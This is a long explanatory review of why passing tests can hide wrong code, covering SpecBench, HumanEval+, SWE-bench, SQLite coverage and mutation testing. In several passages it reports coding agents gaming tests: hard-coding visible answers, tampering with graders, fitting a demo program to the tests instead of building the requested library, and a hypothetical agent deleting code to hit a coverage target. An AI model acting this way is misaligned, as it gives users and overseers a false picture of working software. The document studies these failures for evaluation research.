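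The agent may have fitted its code more closely to the larger set of visible tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding models build or improve other agents, includes clear examples of such fitting. On one group of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its agent look for keywords and follow prepared instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. The agent gained 59.4 points on visible cases but lost 15.1 on held-out ones. Chance could also explain the C compiler result, because the gaps in AIDE runs on that task ranged from 0 to 99 points, and a few unusual runs could shift an average by 25 points.

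On tasks where the gap barely moved, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the combinations were hard to program. That may be right, but the gap would also stay the same if both scores rose by the same amount. Comparing the held-out scores under each suite would show more directly whether the extra tests led to better programs.

An agent could also write its own combined tests, since SpecBench's specifications state that people will use the features together. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features in stages to code they had written earlier. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the new feature passed its hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, the figure fell to 24.5%, and agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of such cases. This suggests that an agent's own tests often miss the same things as its code, especially when it is building on code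 that is already broken.

To test whether asking for more care would help, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two finished tasks. They told some of the agents to check every change against the visible cases and keep the original if nothing did better. These agents submitted their work unchanged more often than the others, but scored no higher on the hidden cases. Repeating the visible checks gave them no information about other cases.

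### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, and say it "reflects the agent gaming the proxy" (the visible score). But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. Far more often, features failed to work together or the program mishandled unusual cases. They say the failed SQL database was not a deliberate hack either. Much of what they call reward hacking may simply be agents' inability to write large programs correctly.

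Their definition comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning and doesn't require bad intent. There is a case for measuring intended and unintended failures together, since someone who receives a broken database is no better off if the failure was unintended.

The trouble is that an honest but imperfect program would have a gap too. Suppose it handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and that errors in different features are independent. It passes about 95% of single-feature tests. A test that combines five features needs all five to work:

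0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The program passes about 77% of these tests, so its gap is 18 points even if the agent never looked at the visible tests. Dijkstra made the same kind of calculation for programs with many components. If the agent then revises the code against the visible tests, it could raise the visible score to 100% and widen the gap, even if each revision is a sensible repair.

Several of SpecBench's results fit this account. Weaker models have larger gaps, as we would expect if the models are struggling with the work. On some tasks, extra visible tests made little difference, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to difficulty. Effort probably matters as well. The Claude Code runs in the benchmark cost about $3.20 each on average, while Carlini's agents spent nearly $20,000 with the same model on their C compiler. That compiler had a much smaller gap than the typical AIDE run on the same task.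 The comparison favors Carlini's compiler because half of the held-out tests came from the suite its agents had worked on, but it is hard to see why spending more would have made the agents more honest.

Large gaps can also occur when exploits are rare. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 of their trials for attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work, such as tampering with the grader or recovering hidden answers. They found such attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Only eight of the attempts earned any score, too few to account for an average gap of 18 points.

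The SQL result is the best evidence that inability doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. The gap was smaller when the visible tests included combined queries, which suggests that the agents then handled more of the held-out queries. They apparently could have built a better database the first time but stopped because the tests passed. This differs from memorizing answers, but the agents still failed to do what the specification asked. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more blatant case. Coding agents that could run the tests used to judge their work put what the tests needed directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library they had been asked to build unused or missing.

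The right fix depends on the cause. A team can add tests if the agent is stopping too soon, and use a stronger model or a smaller task if the agent can't do the work. If the agent is memorizing answers, the team has to inspect the code and keep some tests hidden. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, argues that "reward hacking" covers several different mechanisms and that researchers shouldn't combine them into one rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives examples of undeserved passes caused by weak tests rather than cheating.

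The size of the gap doesn't show which of these happened. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) found that two small language models could not tell exploits from honest failures that had the same gap. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did better and wrongly flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures, but the study had just 14 exploit episodes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Held-out tests can find programs that don't work, but finding out why usually requires looking at the code and how the agent wrote it.

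Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their held-out tests are finite, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct. In the SQL task, a database that gets one in ten combined queries wrong has about a 31% chance of passing 11 independent held-out tests (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). If it passes those and the 15 visible tests, its gap is zero.

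## HumanEval and SWE-bench: wrong programs that pass

SpecBench's programs run to thousands of lines, but much smaller pieces of code can also pass their tests and be wrong. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. In HumanEval, a model writes a single Python function for each task, and in SWE-bench, it repairs an existing project. In both, an answer counts as correct if it passes a test suite, and researchers have since rechecked the accepted answers to see how many were actually correct.

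### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021. Each of its 164 tasks gives a function's name and parameters and a short description in English, and the model has to write the rest. The tasks are easy for current models, but researchers still use them to try out property-based tests and formal proofs. The original test suite averages 9.6 tests per task.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrong function that passed HumanEval's few tests. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, which in Python has no fixed order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order on HumanEval's inputs. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function can return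 [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

To find more cases like this, Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus, which enlarges a test suite in three steps:

1. ChatGPT sees a reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs that are meant to be difficult.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It can then change the results again, and it produces up to 1,000 more inputs per task.
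3. The reference solution and the model's function both run on every input, and any difference in their outputs counts as a failure.

For the leap-year function, an input of 2024 would lead to 2023 and 2025, then to 2022 and 2026, and so on. A thousand different years reached this way must include 1900 or 2100, so the suite would catch the mistake even if ChatGPT supplied no century years.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 functions) to 76.2% (125 functions), so about 20 of the functions that HumanEval had accepted, or 14%, were false passes. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored slightly below ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it by about six tasks on HumanEval+.

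Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built small suites that kept the original tests and added only a few new ones, chosen by different rules. One rule preserved branch coverage by keeping enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs. Another used mutation testing, in which a tool puts small deliberate bugs into the reference solution and the tests have to detect them. A third kept enough tests to reject all the wrong functions written by models other than the one being scored. The scores below are GPT-4's, and the last column converts them into numbers of functions.

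| Test suite | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score | Functions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 145 |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 141 |
| Chosen for deliberate bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 136 |
| Chosen for other models' mistakes | 13.8 | 78.7% | 129 |
| Chosen by all three rules | 16.1 | 78.0% | 128 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 125 |

The tests chosen for coverage caught only 4 of the 20 false passes, while about four extra tests per task, chosen to catch other models' mistakes, caught 16. Different models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so collecting wrong programs is a good way to decide which tests to write.

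EvalPlus relies on correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's. One of these solutions was meant to check whether a date is valid. Its author wrote a condition of the form "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30", without brackets. Python groups the "and" first, so the function rejected every date with a day above 30, including valid ones such as 31 December 1999. It still passed all of HumanEval's tests. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

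For 83 of the tasks, they also wrote rules stating which inputs are allowed, and discarded generated inputs that broke them. This is sensible when the task description doesn't say what should happen to a bad input, since two good programs could then behave differently. But it also makes the enlarged suite concentrate on valid inputs, as the torture tests for Claude's C compiler do. The suite would add little testing of a function that should reject 2023.5.

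### Trying again until something passes

GPT-4 had one attempt at each task. Many coding systems instead generate programs until one passes the tests. The proportion of false passes then depends on how often the model writes a correct program.

Suppose a model writes a fresh program on each try and learns nothing from earlier failures. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is right, and let *q* again be the chance that a wrong one passes. Assume for now that a right one always passes. On each try, the tests accept a right program with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Otherwise they reject the candidate and the model tries again. Among the programs that the tests accept, the share that is wrong is therefore

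(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Take a suite that catches 95% of wrong programs, so that *q* = 0.05:

| Chance that a candidate is right | Average tries until one passes | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 83% |

The tests are equally strict in all three rows. In the last row, the model writes 99 wrong programs for every right one. About five of the 99 pass, so accepted programs are wrong about five times as often as they are right.

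Allowing more tries doesn't change the share, because every candidate comes from the same model and is run against the same tests. A program that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Extra tries only make it more likely that the user gets some program that passes. To bring the share in the last row down to 5%, the tests would have to let through only about one in 1,900 wrong programs.

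When a model reads the failing test and revises its program, the revision can raise *p*, the chance that the program is correct, by removing mistakes. It can also raise *q*, the chance that a wrong program passes, as with the line that returned "false" only for 1900. If *p* stays at 0.5 and *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the share of wrong programs among those that pass rises from 5% to 33%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect of repeated attempts. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a similar collection of simple Python tasks. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then used the larger EvalPlus test suites to identify which of those were wrong.

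Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, and for some the share was so large that no number of tries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then among the strongest models. This happens whenever the strong model's first attempt is more likely to be right than a weak model's program that has passed the tests. A weaker model has a lower *p*, so the formula predicts that more of its accepted programs will be wrong even if its mistakes are no harder to detect than other models'. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks, which may be so but isn't needed to explain the pattern.

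They also found that the share of false passes rises with the number of tries. This is consistent with the formula because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The model soon finds a passing program for the easy ones, so later tries mostly go to hard tasks, where *p* is low. Stroebl and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks were easy for this model, with an 87% chance of a right answer on each try, and the other 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. A wrong program passed a quarter of the time. With these values, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first try are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share approaches 63%, the figure for hard tasks alone.

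At some point another try does more harm than good, even if computing is free. Suppose a false pass harms the user as much as a correct program helps. On a hard task, each try by this model has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a false pass, so on average it does net harm. For the whole mix of tasks, it is best to give up after two tries. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. For some models and levels of harm, it was zero.

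These models are old, and the formula gives little cause for concern about a model that gets nearly every task right on its first attempt. But people also give stronger models harder tasks. The chance of success on the particular task, *p*, matters more than the model's average, and a user who has watched an agent fail 30 times has reason to think *p* is low.

### An array that changed when it shouldn't

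A wrong program can also pass tests chosen to differ from one another. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model proposed 32 tests and a selection step kept 16, setting aside invalid tests, tests with repeated inputs, and tests that accepted and rejected exactly the same candidate programs as another test, since such a test adds no information about those candidates.

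One task involved two lists of numbers, A and B. The program had to carry out a series of operations, which could change one number in a list, find the smallest number in part of a list, or copy the whole of one list into the other. One candidate performed the copy by writing `A = B`. In Python this doesn't copy anything. It makes A a second name for the list that B already refers to, a situation known as *aliasing*. A short example shows the effect:

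```
A = [5, 6]
B = [1, 2]
A = B            # meant to copy B into A
B[0] = 9         # should change only B
print(min(A))    # prints 2, but should print 1
```

When the first number in B changes to 9, A changes too, so the smallest number in A is now 2. If the programmer had made a real copy with `A = B[:]`, A would still contain 1 and 2.

The candidate passed all 16 selected tests but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests. The bug appears only if a test copies a list, changes either the original or the copy, and then checks the other one. A test that skips the change, or checks only the list it changed, gets the right answer. The 16 tests all had different inputs and accepted different sets of candidates, but their series of operations were short, and none contained those three steps in that order. As with the SQL database in SpecBench, each operation seemed to work until a test combined them.

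Nunez and Najafirad also report that, on problems the model hadn't trained on, 86.8% of the candidates that passed all 16 tests passed the reference tests. The other 13.2% were false passes. The true share of false passes may be higher, because the reference tests can miss mistakes too.

### Patches to real projects

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the project's code from that time, and has to produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers changed or added with their own solution. At least one of these fails on the old code and has to pass on the patched code, and others check that existing features still work. The model doesn't see the new tests, so they are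 held-out. Most research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 software developers looked for unfair or irrelevant tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding systems. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed in their own solution. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests for the issue, but its output didn't work with Django's existing function for decoding that data, an error that a test in another file would have caught.

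Other mistakes might escape all of a project's tests, so Wang and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' patch. They used differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and treats any difference in behavior as a possible bug. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the patches affect and that existing tests call directly. It shows both patches to a language model (GPT-4o mini) and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test that distinguishes the patches 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results.

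PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't always a mistake, since the issue may allow either behaviour, and the developers' patch may contain unrelated changes. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 patches certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the remaining 51. They call for benchmarks with better-specified issues, because it is often impossible to tell from the issue alone which behaviour its author wanted.

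One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it refuse ordinary points as well when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. In simplified form, the faulty check worked like this:

```
for x in coords:
    if im(x):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

`im(x)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate, which is zero for an ordinary number. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves it unevaluated, and Python treats the resulting expression as true whatever its value would be. The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The generated patch instead ran the check only when evaluation was on. With evaluation off, it therefore accepted the user's ordinary point, but also any point with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should have rejected.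 SWE-bench's tests for this issue didn't try such a point, so the patch passed.

Half of the 22 wrong patches dealt with the issue but broke something else. Among all 77 patches, the difference in behaviour came from something extra in the generated patch in 27.3% of cases and from something missing in only 5.2%. A test written for the issue is well suited to detecting a missing change, but it may never run the extra code.

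Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the systems' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be well above 11%. If all of them were wrong, it would be about 30%.

### Revising a patch to suit a test

The coding systems in that study were judged by tests they hadn't seen. In practice an issue rarely comes with a test, so some systems write their own from the issue's description and revise the patch until it passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) examines *test overfitting* in this setting, which means producing code that passes the tests it was written against but fails others it should pass.

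One study used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one generated patch and one generated test for each. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test without revision, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Only 22 more patches then passed, and 14 of them failed the hidden tests. This raised the overall share of false passes to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

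One of the issues was that Django displayed data in JSON, a common text format, with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The generated test used only one value, {"foo": "bar"}. After revision, the patch converted values to JSON text and passed. But some Python values can't be converted to JSON, and for these the patch displayed the placeholder that Django uses for empty fields, so a user would have seen a field that looked empty when it contained data. The developers' tests included such a value and required Django to show it in its ordinary Python form.

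The model revised only the patches that had failed the first time, and many of those were probably for harder tasks, so the 14 failures out of 22 don't show that revision makes code worse. Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes become more common on later tries even when a model starts afresh each time, so some of the increase would have occurred anyway. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test's code from Claude and revealing little more than whether the patch had passed, and 13 of the 18 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests. With less additional information in the prompt, 8 of 14 failed. If reading the test had been the main cause of the failures, hiding it should have helped more clearly, though these groups are too small to settle the matter.

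Revision produced a net gain of only 5 tasks out of 220. Eight revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of them had already passed before revision, and revision broke 2 other patches that had been correct.

Ahmed and colleagues also let the models revise their patches against the developers' own tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other tests in the project. Even a good test for a new feature checks only that feature, so an agent has to run the project's older tests as well.

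Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches as if they were deciding whether to accept them. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for how often they also rejected human patches that their projects had accepted. Some of the objections were to code quality, so the figure doesn't measure how often incorrect patches pass. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would. Still, working code that is hard to maintain is a problem for a project, and the tests don't detect it.

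### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs. In Nunez and Najafirad's experiment, 53.7% of the candidates that passed 12 to 15 of the 16 generated tests were correct according to the reference tests. A correct program should pass every valid test, so either the reference tests missed many bugs or some of the generated tests expected wrong answers. The second explanation is more likely, because a model had to work out each expected answer. An agent that revised one of those correct programs until it passed all 16 tests would have made it worse.

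Tests written by people have the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems where faults were most likely, so that rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, have such tests, even though developers had screened all 500 for them. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to be broken.

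A test can reject a correct program by checking for a detail that nobody asked for. Suppose an issue reports that a calendar library treats 1900 as a leap year, and the developers fix it by adding a function called `is_century`. If their test calls `is_century(1900)`, it will fail on any patch that corrects the leap-year rule without adding a function of that name. A model can pass only by guessing the name or reproducing it from its training data.

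We might expect such strict tests at least to make a pass more trustworthy, but they can do the opposite. Let *c* be the chance that the tests accept a correct program, which the formula for repeated tries took to be 1. The share of wrong programs among those accepted becomes

(1 − *p*)*q* / (*cp* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, wrong programs make up 5% of those that pass when every correct program passes. If only one correct program in ten passes, that share rises to 33%, even though wrong programs pass at the same rate as before, because there are fewer correct programs among those that pass.

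## SQLite and what full code coverage shows

On HumanEval, extra tests chosen for branch coverage caught only 4 of the 20 incorrect GPT-4 solutions that had passed the original tests. Even so, many teams use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, to decide whether they have tested enough. The developers of the database SQLite have taken coverage testing about as far as possible, and they still find bugs by other means.

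### Lines, branches and conditions

*Line coverage*, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. *Branch coverage* is stricter. A branch is a point where the program can go one of two ways, such as an "if" statement, and full branch coverage requires the tests to go both ways at every branch.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) applies to decisions that combine several conditions. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which that condition and the decision's outcome change while the other conditions stay the same. An American aviation standard requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, as Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014).

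Here is a second attempt at the leap-year function, with two conditions:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0:
        return True
    return False
```

Tests on 2023 and 2024 run every line and take the "if" both ways, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. MC/DC needs a third year:

| Year | Divisible by 4? | Not divisible by 100? | Leap year? |
|---|---|---|---|
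| 2023 | no | yes | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | yes | no | no |

Between 2023 and 2024, only the first condition changes, and the result changes with it. Between 1900 and 2024, only the second condition changes, and the result changes again. Because the code has a condition for century years, MC/DC requires the tester to try one. The function still gets 2000 wrong because it has no rule for years divisible by 400. Choosing 2000 would expose the bug, but a tester can complete the table with 1900 or 2100 and see every test pass.

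### 590 lines of tests for every line of code

According to SQLite's page *How SQLite Is Tested*, version 3.42.0, from May 2023, had about 155,800 lines of C, excluding blank lines and comments. It had 590 times as much test code and scripts, about 92 million lines. One of its four main test collections achieves 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC on the core of the program. The developers count branches in the machine code, where a compiler usually produces a separate branch for each condition, so their branch coverage is close to MC/DC.

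The 100% applies to the core in its default configuration and excludes extensions. It also leaves out some *defensive code*, which checks for things that should never happen. The developers put these checks inside markers called ALWAYS and NEVER. When they measure coverage, the markers turn the checks into constants, which don't count as branches. In most other test runs, the program stops with an error if a marked check gives the unexpected result.

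SQLite's developers call full coverage "an extremely effective method for locating and preventing bugs", but they don't say how many bugs it has caught. The main benefit they describe is confidence when they change the code. Since the tests run every branch, a change that breaks a distant part of the program is likely to make a test fail.

Measuring coverage also requires a specially compiled version of SQLite, so the developers run the tests again on the ordinary version and compare the output. Any difference means the code relies on behaviour C doesn't define, or that the compiler or SQLite has some other bug. Over a decade, they have run into bugs in GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. They add that full coverage takes a lot of work and probably isn't worth it for a typical application.

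### Bugs in code that the tests had run

A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other obvious faults. Older fuzzers generated inputs blindly. American Fuzzy Lop, which Michal Zalewski created in 2014, records the path each input takes through the program, keeps the inputs that take new paths, and alters them to produce more.

The fuzzer was good at finding obscure bugs in SQLite. Most were failed assertions, where a condition the developers had expected always to be true was false. It also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong results. The researcher Manuel Rigger later built fuzzers that can recognize wrong results, and he found many more of them, mostly in unusual conversions between data types.

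The developers don't say exactly where these bugs were. But if the core already had full coverage, as their account suggests, any bug in its ordinary code was in a branch that the tests had run. This is possible because a line can work for one input and fail for another:

```
def average(total, count):
    return total / count
```

A single test with a total of 10 and a count of 2 covers this function completely, but the function crashes when the count is 0.

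SQLite's developers also report that code with full MC/DC tends to be more vulnerable to fuzzing, while code that withstands fuzzing tends to have much lower coverage. Tests can't cover a defensive check that no known input triggers, so a team that wants 100% coverage has a reason to delete it. A fuzzer may later find an input that the check would have caught. The developers recommend MC/DC for making code robust in normal use and fuzzing for making it robust against attack.

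The ALWAYS and NEVER markers ease this conflict by letting the developers keep a defensive check without lowering their coverage score, but a score of 100% no longer means that the tests covered every branch in the released program. An agent with a coverage target could simply delete the check instead. If tests run 90 of a program's 100 lines and the agent removes the other 10, coverage rises to 100% without any new tests.

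SQLite's developers now use most of their testing compute time for fuzzing. Their own fuzzer runs on about 16 processor cores and checks some 500 million cases a day. Full coverage still helps because it lets them fix the bugs the fuzzer finds with little risk of breaking something else.

### A missing rule has no line to cover

The original leap-year function has one line, `return year % 4 == 0`, and one condition. A test on 2024 runs the line and makes the condition true, and a test on 2023 makes it false. These two tests give 100% line coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC, but the function is wrong for 1900. Coverage measures only how thoroughly tests exercise the existing code, so a coverage report can't show that the century rule is missing.

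With the same two tests, a correct function looks worse:

```
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This line has three conditions, each of which can be true or false, so there are six outcomes to cover. For 2023, the first condition is false and Python skips the rest. For 2024, the first two are true and Python skips the third. The tests cover three of the six outcomes, so adding the correct rule has lowered the coverage score from 100% to 50%.

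*Is 100 Percent Code Coverage Enough*, a white paper from Hitex, which sells testing tools, describes two weaknesses of code coverage. It is insensitive to calculations, as with the average, and it cannot detect omissions. Claude's C compiler is a larger example of the second weakness, since tests could run every line of it without revealing that it never checks the number of arguments in a function call. To find such an omission, someone has to compare the program with its specification or with another program that implements the rule.

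### Changing the program to test the tests

A test can cover code without checking the result. Mutation testing, which Liu and colleagues used to select tests for HumanEval, is stricter than coverage because it measures whether tests detect changes to the code. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as an altered number or a reversed condition. The suite "kills" a mutant if any test fails on it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

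Suppose a tool changes the 4 in the original leap-year function to 2. The mutant treats every even year as a leap year, but it gives the right answers for 2023 and 2024, so it survives. Adding a test on 2022 kills it. A change from 4 to 8 would still survive, because 2024 is divisible by 8, so the tester also adds 2020.

The suite now catches every change from 4 to another positive whole number. To pass the tests for 2020 and 2024, the new number would have to divide both years, and therefore their difference, 4. The only such numbers besides 4 are 1 and 2, and both give the wrong answer for 2022. The number needs no further tests, but the function passes all four tests and is still wrong for 1900.

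Mutation testing can only change existing code, so it can't remove a century rule that the function never had. If the function had the rule, a tool could remove it and report that the tests still passed, which would prompt the tester to add a test for 1900.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Changing 4 to −4 makes no difference because the same years are divisible by both, so no test can kill this *equivalent mutant*. No program can recognize all such mutants, so a person often has to examine the ones that survive the tests.

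SQLite's developers apply mutation testing to the machine code. A script takes each branch in turn, makes the program either always jump or never jump there, and checks whether any test fails. Many branches exist only to save time, such as one in a function that turns table names into numbers for faster lookup. If that branch is changed, every name gets the number 0, and SQLite still finds the right table, but more slowly. The developers mark such branches so that the script skips them.

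### Do suites with higher coverage catch more bugs?

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the tests that each program's developers had written, with 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests. They used mutants as substitutes for real bugs and compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

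Across suites of all sizes, τ, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites usually run more code and kill more mutants, so suite size could explain the correlation. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. It fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a date and time library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. The strictest form of coverage predicted the results about as well as line coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but is a bad target.

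In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed. Suppose a developer adds 50 tests, and they catch more bugs because they run code that no earlier test reached. Comparing only suites of equal size removes much of this effect, so the correlation between coverage and bugs caught falls even though coverage is the reason the new tests helped. Developers also don't write tests by drawing a fixed number at random. Another 2014 study, by Gopinath and colleagues, found a strong correlation between line coverage and killed mutants across 250 Java projects, and accounting for suite size didn't improve its predictions.

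Chen and colleagues object on statistical grounds to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs among suites of equal size. Of the 6,068 tests available for one of the bugs, 23 detected it, so a random tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23. When nearly every suite detects the bug, there is little difference left for a mutation score to predict. Chen and colleagues calculate that the correlation could then be at most 0.56, even if the relationship were perfect. The objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants each suite detected instead of whether it detected one particular bug.

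Chen and colleagues seem right that coverage can be useful even if its correlation with effectiveness is weaker when suite size is fixed. In their own data on 231 real bugs, suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the bug, though they also contained more tests. But a developer can't infer from this how reliable a suite with 90% coverage is. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study of 100 open-source Java projects by Kochhar and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs after release. That result is hard to interpret too, because popular projects may receive more bug reports. The paper also cites work by Chekam and colleagues, in which suites detected markedly more bugs only once coverage was high. The random suites that Inozemtseva and Holmes used rarely reached such high coverage.

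### Tests that models write

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier studies with 101,123 tests for 318 Java functions with known bugs. Eleven models, mostly from 2025, had written the tests. Models with higher average coverage also tended to have higher mutation scores, but among suites from the same model, coverage was only weakly related to mutation scores or the detection of real bugs. Writing more tests made little difference. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100% but widely varying mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.11 between the two.

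Coverage became an unreliable guide when the models received the buggy version of a function and had to write tests that exposed the bug. Mutation testing doesn't work there, because it starts from tests that pass on the existing code. A test that expects "false" for 1900 fails on the faulty leap-year function, so the tester would have to remove it before generating any mutants. An agent testing its own new code is in the same situation, since the code may already be wrong.

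In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to write tests for 895 complex Java functions. They used four methods, including asking for the tests directly, asking for a plan first, and giving the model a list of surviving mutants so it could improve its tests. Each combination of model, method and function produced one test file, for a total of 14,320. Of these, 10,329 ran successfully and went into the main analysis. Another 623 failed because they expected a result that the function didn't return. Coverage tools can still count the code that runs before such a failure as covered.

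For each function, Shi and colleagues listed inputs worth trying, based mainly on the types of its parameters. For a number, these inputs included zero and a negative value. For text or a list, they included an empty value and *null*, which in Java means no object. On average, the tests tried a negative number in only 23.8% of the places where the researchers had listed one, null in 34.8% and an empty value in 38.8%. The tests tried both "true" and "false" in more than 90%.

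This Java condition shows how branch coverage can miss such a gap:

```
if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())
```

Testing one empty text and one non-empty text gives the "if" full branch coverage, even though neither test uses null. MC/DC would require a test with null, because the first condition has to be true in some test. But it wouldn't if the programmer had forgotten to check for null. A list of test inputs based on the parameter's type would still include null. For the leap-year function, such a list would omit 1900 but include year 0 and negative years, and the author would have to decide whether to accept them.

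The tests also checked little of the error handling. When Shi and colleagues emptied the blocks of code that handle errors, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. PIT, a widely used mutation tool, gave a higher score of 44.5% for these blocks, but it had created mutants for fewer than half of them, and for only 1.4% of statements that deliberately raise an error. A high mutation score is therefore little evidence that the tests check the kinds of code that a tool rarely changes.

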